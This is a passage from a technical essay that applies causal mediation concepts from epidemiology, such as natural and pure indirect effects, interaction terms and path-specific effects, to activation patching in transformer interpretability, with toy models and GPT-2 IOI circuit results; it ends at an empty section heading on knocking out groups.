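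The controlled direct effect is the difference in output between the two prompts when the experimenter fixes the component at m*. In the toy model it is 1 + 3m*, or 2.5 when m* is 0.5. Mean ablation at 0.5 also gives 2.5, but only by coincidence. The controlled direct effect measures what travels through the bypass, because the prompt changes while the component stays fixed. Mean ablation changes the component and leaves the prompt alone. When m* is 0, the ablation effect is 5 and the controlled direct effect is 1.

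Epidemiologists call the total effect minus the controlled direct effect the portion eliminated, because it is the part of the exposure's effect that would disappear if everyone's mediator were fixed at m*. Here it is 5 − 3m*, so using it as the component's share of the effect makes that share depend on the choice of m*. It equals the NIE when m* is the corrupted activation and the PIE when m* is the clean one.

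When M is fixed at other values, the portion eliminated need not be an indirect effect, as Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. If M is 1 on both prompts, the clean and corrupted runs give 6 and 2, a total effect of 4. Fixing M at 0 shrinks the difference to 1, so the portion eliminated is 3, even though changing the prompt does not affect M. Miles objects that this quantity can reflect either mediation or interaction and cannot distinguish them. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) reviews VanderWeele's four-part decomposition, which separates interaction from mediation and includes the controlled direct effect.

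### Swapping the clean and corrupted labels

Nothing in a network marks the Eiffel Tower prompt as clean and the Colosseum prompt as corrupted. If an experimenter swaps the labels and keeps the same outcome measure, noising now starts from the prompt formerly called corrupted:

new NIE = Y(a') − Y(a', M(a)) = −PIE

Swapping the labels in the toy model changes the NIE from 5 to −2, the PIE from 2 to −5 and the total effect from 6 to −6. The interaction term, NIE minus PIE, is 3 under either labelling. Miles notes that, for patients, Pearl's natural indirect effect likewise becomes the negative of the other version when the treated state is the reference.

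The word "pure" therefore describes the reference state, not the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that "exclusively flows through the given component", but it also depends on the bypass, whose corrupted value in the denoised run helps determine how the rest of the network responds to the patch. If the labels were swapped, the same definition would make the effect of size 5 the pure one. Gao and colleagues list "pure direct effect" as another name for the natural direct effect, which also holds the other variable, here the mediator, at its reference level. A PIE is most natural to interpret when the corrupted prompt is a true baseline where the task is absent, such as an ABC prompt.

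Relabelling also implies that noising and denoising can have the same average effect when both prompts are valid examples of the task. In Zhang and Nanda's version of the IOI task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces another IOI sentence, and changing it back restores the original. Each sentence is equally likely to be the clean or the corrupted prompt. The outcome measures preference for the clean prompt's answer, so swapping the labels reverses its sign. Noising a pair in one order therefore gives the same result as denoising it in the other. In the toy model, the two orders give 5 and 2 for noising and 2 and 5 for denoising, so both average 3.5. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work, but on their IOI prompts the average effects must agree apart from sampling error.

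Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by average NIE and by average PIE, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical order. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.51 with ABC prompts. They attribute the high correlation to the similarity of the clean and corrupted prompts, which they say keeps interactions small. Symmetry could also explain it, because interactions of opposite sign in the two orders cancel in the average, however large they are. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that interactions are small within individual pairs.

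### Drawing the activation from a pool

Heimersheim and Nanda treat "resample ablation" as another name for noising. Here it means the variant in which the replacement comes from a randomly chosen prompt instead of the clean prompt's own partner. Epidemiologists have a similar device. They replace a patient's own M(a') with G(a'), a random draw from the untreated values of patients with the same baseline characteristics. The randomised interventional indirect effect is

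E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))]

The interventional indirect effect became popular because researchers can identify it without cross-world independence, even when there is intermediate confounding. Resample ablation does not match it exactly, because resample ablation usually starts from the untouched clean run, Y(a), whereas the first term of the interventional effect also uses a random draw. To estimate the same quantity, an experimenter would have to shuffle activations among the clean prompts as well.

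Miles argues that this effect does not measure mediation. He proposes a minimal requirement, the sharp null criterion, that an indirect effect should be zero if changing the mediator from its untreated to its treated value makes no difference to any individual's outcome. The NIE meets this requirement and the randomised effect does not. In his counterexample, the exposure affects the mediator in some people and the mediator affects the outcome in others, but never both in the same person. Nobody has a mediated effect, yet with a yes-or-no outcome the randomised effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4. The randomised effect can also have the wrong sign. In another example, the mediated effect is positive for a minority and zero for everyone else, but the randomised effect can be negative if the minority is less than a quarter of the population.

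The criticism also applies to networks whenever a study draws activations across prompt pairs. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are questions and half are stories. On questions, the component's activation is 1 for both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the output follows the toy equation. On stories, the activation falls from 1 to 0, but the later layers do not use it and Y = B. Noising or denoising any matched pair therefore gives an effect of 0. If replacements are instead drawn from all the corrupted prompts, half of them are 0. The output on clean questions then falls from 6 to 1 half the time, an average drop of 2.5, and the output on stories does not change. Averaged over the dataset, resample ablation gives an effect of 1.25 for a component that mediates nothing on any pair. The randomised interventional effect is also 1.25, because every clean activation is 1 and shuffling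 them changes nothing.

*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) points out that randomised direct and indirect effects do not add up to the ordinary total effect. In this example they add up to 3, while the ordinary total effect, which is the average difference between the clean and corrupted runs, is 2.5.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, whom Miles quotes, had expected such cases only "in extremely unusual settings", since they require no overlap between the two groups. Miles replies that assuming some overlap makes the test for whether mediation exists valid, but doesn't make the direction of the effect reliable. In a network, an experimenter can compute the indirect effect for every pair, and so doesn't need to know how rare these cases are. Drawing only from prompts of the same type would remove the false effect in the example,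 and narrowing the pool to the prompt's own partner turns resampling back into noising.

The randomised effect does have a valid meaning as a comparison of two policies. Miles illustrates this with a study of whether adherence (how consistently patients took their pills) mediated the difference between two drug regimens among HIV patients in Nigeria. The estimate was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. If it were exact, it would mean that, with everyone on one regimen, treatment failure would be 0.14 percentage points more common if adherence levels were drawn at random from those typical of that regimen rather than the other. Miles writes that even then it would not show that adherence mediated the effect for any patient. The analogous quantity for a network is how much performance suffers when a component receives an activation unrelated to the current prompt. Resample ablation measures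 this well and is useful when a prompt has no natural counterpart.

### Advice on choosing a patch

Early studies differed in what they put in place of an activation. Some used zeros, while others added random noise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) preferred activations from another prompt, citing the argument that zeros and means push the model too far from activations it could actually have. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, still found no consensus on which replacement to use.

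Zhang and Nanda compared ways to corrupt the prompt. One method, causal tracing, adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the key words, then restores clean activations one place at a time. This is denoising, so it estimates a PIE, but the reference input a' is a set of noisy vectors that matches no text. Replacing the words with similar ones ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") changes the reference and therefore the estimand. In their tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. They recommended replacing words where possible, because such noise never occurs in training.

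The following year, *How to use and interpret activation patching* advised researchers to patch between prompts rather than ablate in most situations, and to choose between noising and denoising based on the circuit they expect. In an idealised case where the output needs both M and B (Y = MB), noising M has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. If either is enough (Y = M + B − MB), noising M has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component completely.

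Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that denoising a late component can hide the earlier components it depends on. In their hypothetical example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its clean activation already includes the information from the head.

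Later work gives reasons to run both noising and denoising. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines them so that a search recovers both types of circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by exactly the interaction term, so comparing them measures the interaction. The difference can be large. On the IOI task with ABC prompts, the rank correlation between the two orderings of heads fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Running both takes only modest extra compute. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, counting the clean and corrupted runs, and adding denoising brings the total to 290.

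## Interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Noising and denoising give different results for a component whenever its effect depends on what the bypass carries. The equivalent in epidemiology is exposure-mediator interaction, where the mediator affects exposed people differently from unexposed people. When two causes interact, their combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* (Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a smaller combined effect, called negative interaction. Patients with a certain inflammatory nerve disease improve on infusions of immunoglobulin (antibodies) and on plasmapheresis, which filters the blood. Giving both brings less benefit than expected, because plasmapheresis removes the immunoglobulin.

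A mediator can also interact with the exposure that produces it. Mutlu, Swanson and colleagues (2018), in *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, studied such a case. Smoking raises the risk of ischemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. It may do so partly by widening the venules, which are very small veins. The team measured venules in retinal photographs of 9,109 people in Rotterdam who had never had a stroke. Over an average of 12.5 years, 665 of them had an ischemic stroke. The team estimated that smoking raised the risk by 41%, and divided that increase into four parts:

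- 77% was the effect smoking would still have if everyone's venules had the same reference width.
- 4% came from interaction between smoking and the venule width that people would have had anyway.
- 15% came from interaction between smoking and the widening that smoking itself causes.
- 4% was the effect that this widening would have even in people who were not smoking.

The venules therefore mediate 19% of smoking's effect as measured by the NIE, which is the sum of the last two parts, and 4% as measured by the PIE, which is the last part alone. These figures rest on observational data and on all the no-confounding assumptions. The 95% confidence interval for the total increase was 10% to 67%. An experimenter can compute the same parts exactly in a network.

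### The four-way decomposition

VanderWeele introduced the division into four parts. It requires the researcher to choose a reference value m* for the mediator. The table gives the formulas in the general form used by Gao and colleagues, rearranged to show which differences are being compared. The last column applies the formulas to the toy model Y = 2M + B + 3MB, where M and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

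| Part | Formula | Toy model, m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect (neither mediation nor interaction) | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 |
| Reference interaction (interaction only) | [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*)] | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 |
| Mediated interaction (both) | [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| PIE (mediation only) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | 2 − 0 = 2 |

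The four parts add up to the total effect of 6. The reference interaction is negative because m* is set to 0.5. With the component at that value, changing the prompt adds half of the 3MB term, so the controlled direct effect includes 1.5 that would not arise with the component at its corrupted value of 0. The reference interaction subtracts this 1.5. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction would be 1 and 0 if m* were 0, and 4 and −3 if m* were 1, but their sum is always the natural direct effect of 1.

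The mediated interaction (3) and the PIE (2) do not depend on the reference value m*, and they sum to the NIE (5). The mediated interaction is therefore NIE minus PIE, the quantity called INT. A patching study can calculate INT from the clean, corrupted, noised and denoised runs without choosing a reference value.

### AND gates and OR gates

In each of two idealised cases, which researchers call an AND gate and an OR gate, one kind of patch misses a component. The output needs both M and B in an AND gate, but only one of them in an OR gate. The interaction terms for the two gates have opposite signs.

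| Relation | Formula | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Y = MB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR gate | Y = M + B − MB | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain sum | Y = M + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Denoising one input of an AND gate doesn't change the output because the other input is still corrupted, and noising one input of an OR gate doesn't change it because the other input is enough to keep the output on.

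Ordinary network operations can produce both gates. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is an OR gate when x and y are each 0 or 1. For the same inputs, ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate. The paper tested three automatic search methods on a one-layer transformer built so that two attention heads feed an OR gate, and none of the methods found both heads.

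Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sorted the connections inside GPT-2 small by searching for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection an AND input if only noising found it, an OR input if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. On the IOI task, they then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing one AND input changed the output about as much as removing two, removing one OR input changed it little, and removing two additive inputs changed it much more than removing one. The AND gates typically combined heads with different roles in the IOI circuit, and the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role.

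These results support the labels as rough descriptions, but how connections are sorted depends on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabeled as AND inputs. To address this, Chen and colleagues keep the same number of connections in both circuits, assuming that this aligns them best. The labels can also hide a mixture of additive and interaction effects. In the toy model, noising and denoising both find the component, so it would be labeled additive, although interaction accounts for half of the total effect.

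Whether two contributions interact also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome, as Hilkens and colleagues note for medical data. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the logit difference is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the component and its bypass each add 2. On the logit scale, the contributions add up and INT is 0. But the probability of the right answer is 0.50 on the corrupted prompt, 0.88 with either contribution alone and 0.98 with both. On the probability scale, the PIE is therefore 0.38, the NIE is 0.10 and INT is −0.28. The component resembles an input to an OR gate on this scale only because probability flattens out as it approaches 1.

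### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula that shows what makes INT large or small. A component and its bypass both add vectors to the residual stream, and the later layers compute the logit difference from the sum. We write Ψ(z) for the logit difference as a function of the stream z at that point, and z' for the stream in the corrupted run. Switching to the clean prompt changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. The four runs then give:

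- corrupted run: Ψ(z')
- denoised run: Ψ(z' + δ_M)
- noised run: Ψ(z' + δ_B)
- clean run: Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B)

The four streams are the corners of a parallelogram. To describe the points inside it, let

g(s, t) = Ψ(z' + sδ_M + tδ_B),

where s and t run from 0 to 1. The PIE is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 with t at 0, and the NIE is the same change with t at 1. Each is the integral of the slope ∂g/∂s, so their difference is

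INT = ∫₀¹ [∂g/∂s(s, 1) − ∂g/∂s(s, 0)] ds = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t dt ds.

By the chain rule, the mixed derivative equals δ_Mᵀ H δ_B. H is the Hessian of Ψ, a matrix of second derivatives that records how the slope in one direction changes with movement in another. With H̄ for the average of H over the parallelogram,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖H‖.

The bars around a vector denote its length, and ‖H‖ is the greatest curvature in any direction. In the toy model, g(s, t) = 2s + t + 3st. The mixed derivative is 3 everywhere, so its average is 3, which matches the value from the four runs.

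INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add up throughout the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is linear there. The formula with H̄ requires Ψ to be smooth, but these two conditions for zero interaction do not. Unlike ReLU, the activation functions in GPT-2 are smooth.

The bound on the interaction shrinks when a component's clean and corrupted activations are close together, but a small δ_M also makes the NIE and the PIE small. Halving δ_M roughly halves all three quantities, so the interaction keeps roughly the same share, and a small δ_M does not by itself make the interaction harmless. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested six heads on the IOI task by gradually moving the patched activation from its clean to its corrupted value, and INT grew roughly in proportion to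 the distance. The interaction's share falls when the bypass changes less or when the later layers are less curved.

Some test models have almost no interaction to detect. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use these transformers to evaluate patching methods because they know the right answer in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Contributions are therefore additive unless one operation combines two things that the corruption changes, for instance by comparing two counts. A method can do well on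 most of these models without accounting for interaction, so a good score is weak evidence of how the method will perform on a trained language model.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so it matters in practice whether interaction changes the order. The IOI correlations between the NIE and PIE rankings come from a wider comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which covered five tasks and several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran every patch in full because fast approximations would have added their own errors.

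| Task | Difference between clean and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of the start year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
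| IOI | New names, none repeated (ABC prompts) | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, none repeated (ABC prompts) | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The last two digits of the start year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model receives a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32.

The lowest correlations probably overstate the practical disagreement. Most heads have almost no effect on a given task, so their order is largely due to chance. GPT-2 XL has many more of these heads than GPT-2 small, with 1,200 heads in total compared with 144. But the rankings also differ for the heads that matter most. On the IOI task with ABC prompts, the head ranked first by noising in GPT-2 small is ranked 133rd by denoising.

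Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to prompt similarity, since similar prompts make δ_M and δ_B small, which lowers the bound on INT. If similarity means changing few words, the Greater-Than result fits this explanation poorly, because only two digits change and the correlation is still 0.513. The rival explanation for the swapped names is that opposite interactions cancel when the two prompts could trade places. This also covers subject-verb agreement if singular and plural sentences are equally common as clean prompts, but not Greater-Than, where the corrupted year always ends in 01. Averaging the absolute value of INT over prompt pairs would show which explanation is right, because symmetry lowers the average only by letting positive and negative values cancel.

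In the first study to use mediation analysis on language models, Vig and colleagues found that the total effect of gender on the output was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. Their indirect effect is a PIE, so the sum differs from the total by exactly the interaction term, INT. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Vig's team found that the NIE and the PIE were nearly equal across attention heads and built an assumption of no interaction into their framework. For those heads, the corrupted sentences used by Vig's team differed from the clean ones by a single pronoun, "he" in place of "she", which would keep both δ_M and δ_B small.

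That assumption was reasonable for their sentences but does not carry over to other prompts. Even for gender bias, the later measurement gave a rank correlation of only 0.603. A small component can also have an interaction that is large relative to its own effect, even when the direct and indirect effects add up to nearly the total. For example, if the total effect is 50 and a head has a PIE of 1 and an INT of 1, the direct effect is 48. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 49, within 2% of the total, but noising would give this head twice the effect that denoising does.

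### Interaction in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of the heads in the IOI circuit without using INT, so INT can be compared with their findings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. The table gives average effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
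|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 copies the right name to the output. An ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model has little reason to prefer either name at first, and inserting L9H9's clean output (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. Wang and colleagues had already seen other heads compensate when they knocked out the Name Movers, and such compensation would produce a large negative INT. L9H6's effect even has opposite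 signs under the two patches, ranking as the second most helpful in the model by denoising and among the most harmful by noising.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* argued that a main component usually stays visible despite its backups, because they compensate for only part of the loss, about 70% in one study. By contrast, L9H9's noising effect is only 11% of its denoising effect, though the comparison is loose because the 70% figure does not come from a denoised run.

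L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Noising it lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1.082, while denoising it raises the difference by almost nothing. The head helps to detect that "John" occurs twice, and later heads use this information to turn attention away from "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that an ABC prompt has no repeated name for this mechanism to work on. The choice of outcome also reduces the measured effect of denoising. L5H5's clean activation may well redirect attention among the three names in the ABC prompt, but none of them is "Mary" or "John", so the logit difference hardly changes. A PIE near zero therefore reflects the corrupted prompt at least as much as the head. The other Induction Heads, the Duplicate Token Heads and the Previous Token Heads mostly behave in the same way.

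Both Negative Name Movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. They lower the score of the right answer in both kinds of run, but by less in the clean run. Across the circuit, eight of the 26 heads have a negative average INT. Hilkens and colleagues describe negative interaction as far less common than positive interaction in medicine, but it can arise in many places in a model with redundant heads.

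All these figures are averages over prompts. With 1,000 pairs the averages are precise, but for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs exceeds the magnitude of its mean. The pattern for a group of heads may therefore not hold for a particular sentence.

### Removing the interaction or using it

One response is to treat INT as contamination and rank heads by PIE alone. On the IOI task, this restores L9H9 to first place and moves up the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by NIE. But it also discards most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The published circuit has 26 heads, and neither ranking's top 26 matches it. The top 26 by NIE include all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, while the top 26 by PIE include only one of these, L5H5, in 19th place.

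Choosing more similar prompts also removes the disagreement, but with a similar drawback. When the corruption only swaps the names, the NIE and PIE rankings nearly coincide, but noising then ranks all four Induction Heads outside the top 26. Agreement between the two patches therefore doesn't show that they have found every component involved.

A compromise is to average the NIE and the PIE, which gives each component half of its interaction. L9H9 then scores 1.43 and L5H5 scores 0.55, so neither is overlooked. However, an input to an AND gate and an input to an OR gate both score 0.5, so the average does not distinguish a head that works only in combination with another from one that another head can replace. Chen and colleagues similarly search for a single circuit that performs well under both noising and denoising. Removing this circuit from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing a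 circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that it had captured more of the redundant connections. When run alone, the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that theirs is better.

The alternative is to report INT as a finding. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that epidemiologists too often regard it as a nuisance, and they illustrate its meaning with two diseases. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The whole effect is then mediated interaction, as in an AND gate. High doses of radiation permanently damage the ovaries or testes,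 and the damage causes infertility even after the radiation has ended, so the whole effect is a PIE. A doctor who knew only that tissue damage mediated the effect would not know whether removing the cause could still help.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt this view for networks. A large positive INT means that a head's contribution depends on conditions elsewhere in the model or the prompt, as L5H5's does. A large negative INT means that the head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally. This approach is more informative than a single ranking and requires only the extra patched runs. INT is easier to interpret on the IOI task than it would be elsewhere, because the heads there fall into groups with distinct, independently established roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume such a clean division in other models and tasks, and that INT is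 hard to interpret where many components share a function.

Even in the IOI circuit, INT does not show which part of the model a head depends on, because it treats everything outside the head as a single unit. For example, noising L10H10 has about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, even though its clearly negative INT suggests redundancy with them.

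## Several components that depend on one another

A researcher has to patch several components, first separately and then together, to find out which other heads a given attention head depends on. Epidemiologists face the same problem when an exposure works through several mediators.

### Adding up separate indirect effects

Heavy drinking can raise blood pressure, perhaps partly by adding weight and partly through its effects on the liver. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) examined these routes with data on 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk. The mediators were body mass index, which measures weight relative to height, and the level of a liver enzyme called GGT. Weight affects GGT, but not the reverse.

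The indirect effects through weight and through GGT, estimated separately, need not add up to the indirect effect through both together. Their sum can be too large because the route from drinking to weight to GGT to blood pressure counts towards both. If drinking affected blood pressure only along this route, each mediator would account for 100% of the effect and the sum would be 200%. The sum can also be too small, for example if high weight and high GGT were each enough to raise blood pressure fully. Correcting only one of them would then not lower blood pressure, so both NIEs would be 0, although the two mediators together account for the whole effect. The separate effects are sure to add up only if neither mediator affects the other and their effects on the outcome are additive.

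One solution is to treat the mediators as a single joint mediator and estimate the effect that runs through at least one of them. An unmeasured cause that the mediators share does not bias this estimate, provided that the cause affects the outcome only through the mediators. However, the estimate doesn't measure how much each mediator contributes.

If the order of the mediators is known, a researcher can divide the effect further. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* divides it into three parts: the direct effect, the effect through the first mediator, and the effect through the second but not the first. In the drinking study, the effect through weight would include any part that later passes through GGT. The three parts add up to the total effect because each is the change from switching one more route from its unexposed to its exposed state.

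Daniel and colleagues tried to divide the total effect as finely as possible, into four paths that go through weight alone, GGT alone, both, or neither. The effect of each path depends on the state of the other three, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. If each effect is measured with the other three paths in the unexposed state, the four effects do not generally add up to the total. A researcher can get effects that do add up by starting with every path in its unexposed state and switching them one at a time. Four paths can be switched in 4! = 24 orders, and each order gives a valid decomposition. Three ordered mediators would have eight paths and 8! = 40,320 decompositions.

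In Izhevsk, the choice of version made little difference. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). Depending on the version, the estimated effect through GGT alone was 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, and the effect through neither mediator was 5.07 to 5.25 mmHg. The versions differ only if there is interaction, and there was little evidence of it.

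To separate the path through weight alone from the path through weight and GGT, the study team also needed to know how each man's weight as a heavy drinker related to his weight as a lighter drinker. No data contain both weights for the same man at the same time. The team therefore tried assumptions ranging from no remaining correlation between the two weights to a perfect one, and the results barely changed.

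### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out when this gap appears. Its example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In the paper's simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Pneumonia, antibiotics, painkillers and AZT itself all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

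Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then take its AZT value where it affects survival directly and its no-AZT value where it determines antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call a variable that needs both values at once a recanting witness. The same question about painkillers doesn't cause this problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

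In general, a variable R is a recanting witness if the exposure affects R along a path under study, and R affects the outcome both along a path under study and along a path the researcher wants to exclude. Avin and colleagues proved that when there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments that fix the values of variables can identify the effect along the paths under study. Such experiments can identify it if there are no recanting witnesses and no unmeasured common causes.

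The proof compares two models that agree on every experiment. Each has three equally common types of patient:

| Type | Model 1: R without exposure | Model 1: R with exposure | Model 2: R without exposure | Model 2: R with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of unexposed patients and one third of exposed patients, so a trial cannot distinguish them. But exposure reverses R for everyone in Model 1 and for only one type of patient in Model 2. Suppose the outcome is 0 exactly when R is 0 on both of its routes and a fair coin lands tails. If one route carries the unexposed value of R and the other carries the exposed value, the outcome is never 0 in Model 1 but is 0 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 in Model 2.

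The residual stream carries earlier outputs both into the patched component and around it, which creates a recanting witness for nearly every patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this as a principled reason to suspect that the NIE does not isolate a component's contribution.

Their suspicion is correct, but the theorem does not support it. The theorem applies when we can observe R in only one state for each patient, whereas we can observe both states in a network by running it on both prompts. Also, neither a recanting witness nor interaction implies the other. If all of a network's layers were linear, every component would still have a witness, but noising and denoising would give the same answer. Pearl's headache patient has no witness, but her NIE is 1 and her PIE is 0. The interaction in a transformer comes from the nonlinearity of its later layers.

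### Patching one connection

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops the idea of splitting an exposure into parts, as nicotine-free cigarettes do, so that future trials can test claims about mediation. It proves that this approach is closely tied to the usual nested counterfactuals unless there is a recanting witness. Splitting the exposure doesn't help then, because the two routes separate only after R. An experimenter would have to split R itself, giving one value to one of its effects and another to the rest.

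Path patching does this in a network. An ordinary patch changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. To change it for only one reader, the experimenter takes the stream x that the reader would normally receive, subtracts the head's clean output and adds its corrupted one:

x − h(a) + h(a')

Every other component still reads x. To follow a longer path, the experimenter passes the reader's new output to only one later component, and so on up to the logits. Each step intervenes on a connection, whereas the theorem of Avin and colleagues allows interventions only on variables. An experimenter with access to the weights can therefore compute the effect of any chosen path exactly.

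Path patching removes the identification problem, but the effect of a path still depends on the state of the other paths, so the researcher must still choose a reference state. Suppose component A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, B copies A, and Y = A + B + AB. On the clean prompt, Y is 3. If B alone receives the corrupted value of A, Y falls to 1, so the path through B has an effect of 2. On the corrupted prompt, Y is 0. If B alone receives the clean value of A, Y rises to 1, so the same path has an effect of 1.

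It also cannot list every path effect in a real model. At a single position, a path through one layer of GPT-2 small can use one of the 12 heads or none, and then use the MLP or skip it, giving 13 × 2 = 26 options. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 10¹⁷ paths, without counting the ways heads move information between positions. Wang and colleagues kept their search for the IOI circuit manageable by working backwards and testing only direct connections to the heads they had already found.

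### Cross-interaction

Most studies patch components and not paths, and then use the separate scores to choose a group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive what the separate scores miss. Let Y₀ be the logit difference in the clean run, Y_A and Y_B the values after noising A or B alone, and Y_AB the value after noising both. The cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

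xINT(A, B) = (Y₀ − Y_AB) − (Y₀ − Y_A) − (Y₀ − Y_B)

Rearranging the terms gives a more intuitive form:

xINT(A, B) = (Y_A − Y_AB) − (Y₀ − Y_B)

The first bracket is the effect of noising B when A is already noised, and the second is the effect of noising B alone. Cross-interaction is therefore the change in one component's effect when the other is noised. xINT is positive if either component is enough for the behaviour, because each matters more when the other is noised, and negative if the behaviour needs both, because the first patch already removes the behaviour and the second has no further effect.

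These signs are the reverse of those for INT. Suppose B is A's whole bypass. Noising both A and B then gives the corrupted run, and noising only B gives the corrupted run with A's clean activation, which is the same as denoising A. Substituting these into the formula gives xINT = −INT. A head's INT is therefore the negative of its cross-interaction with everything else at once.

For three components, the joint effect is the sum of three separate effects, three pairwise cross-interactions and a three-way term for whatever remains. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 67,108,837 groups of two or more, of which 325 are pairs. Researchers can't measure them all, so they have to choose which groups to test.

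### Knocking out groups

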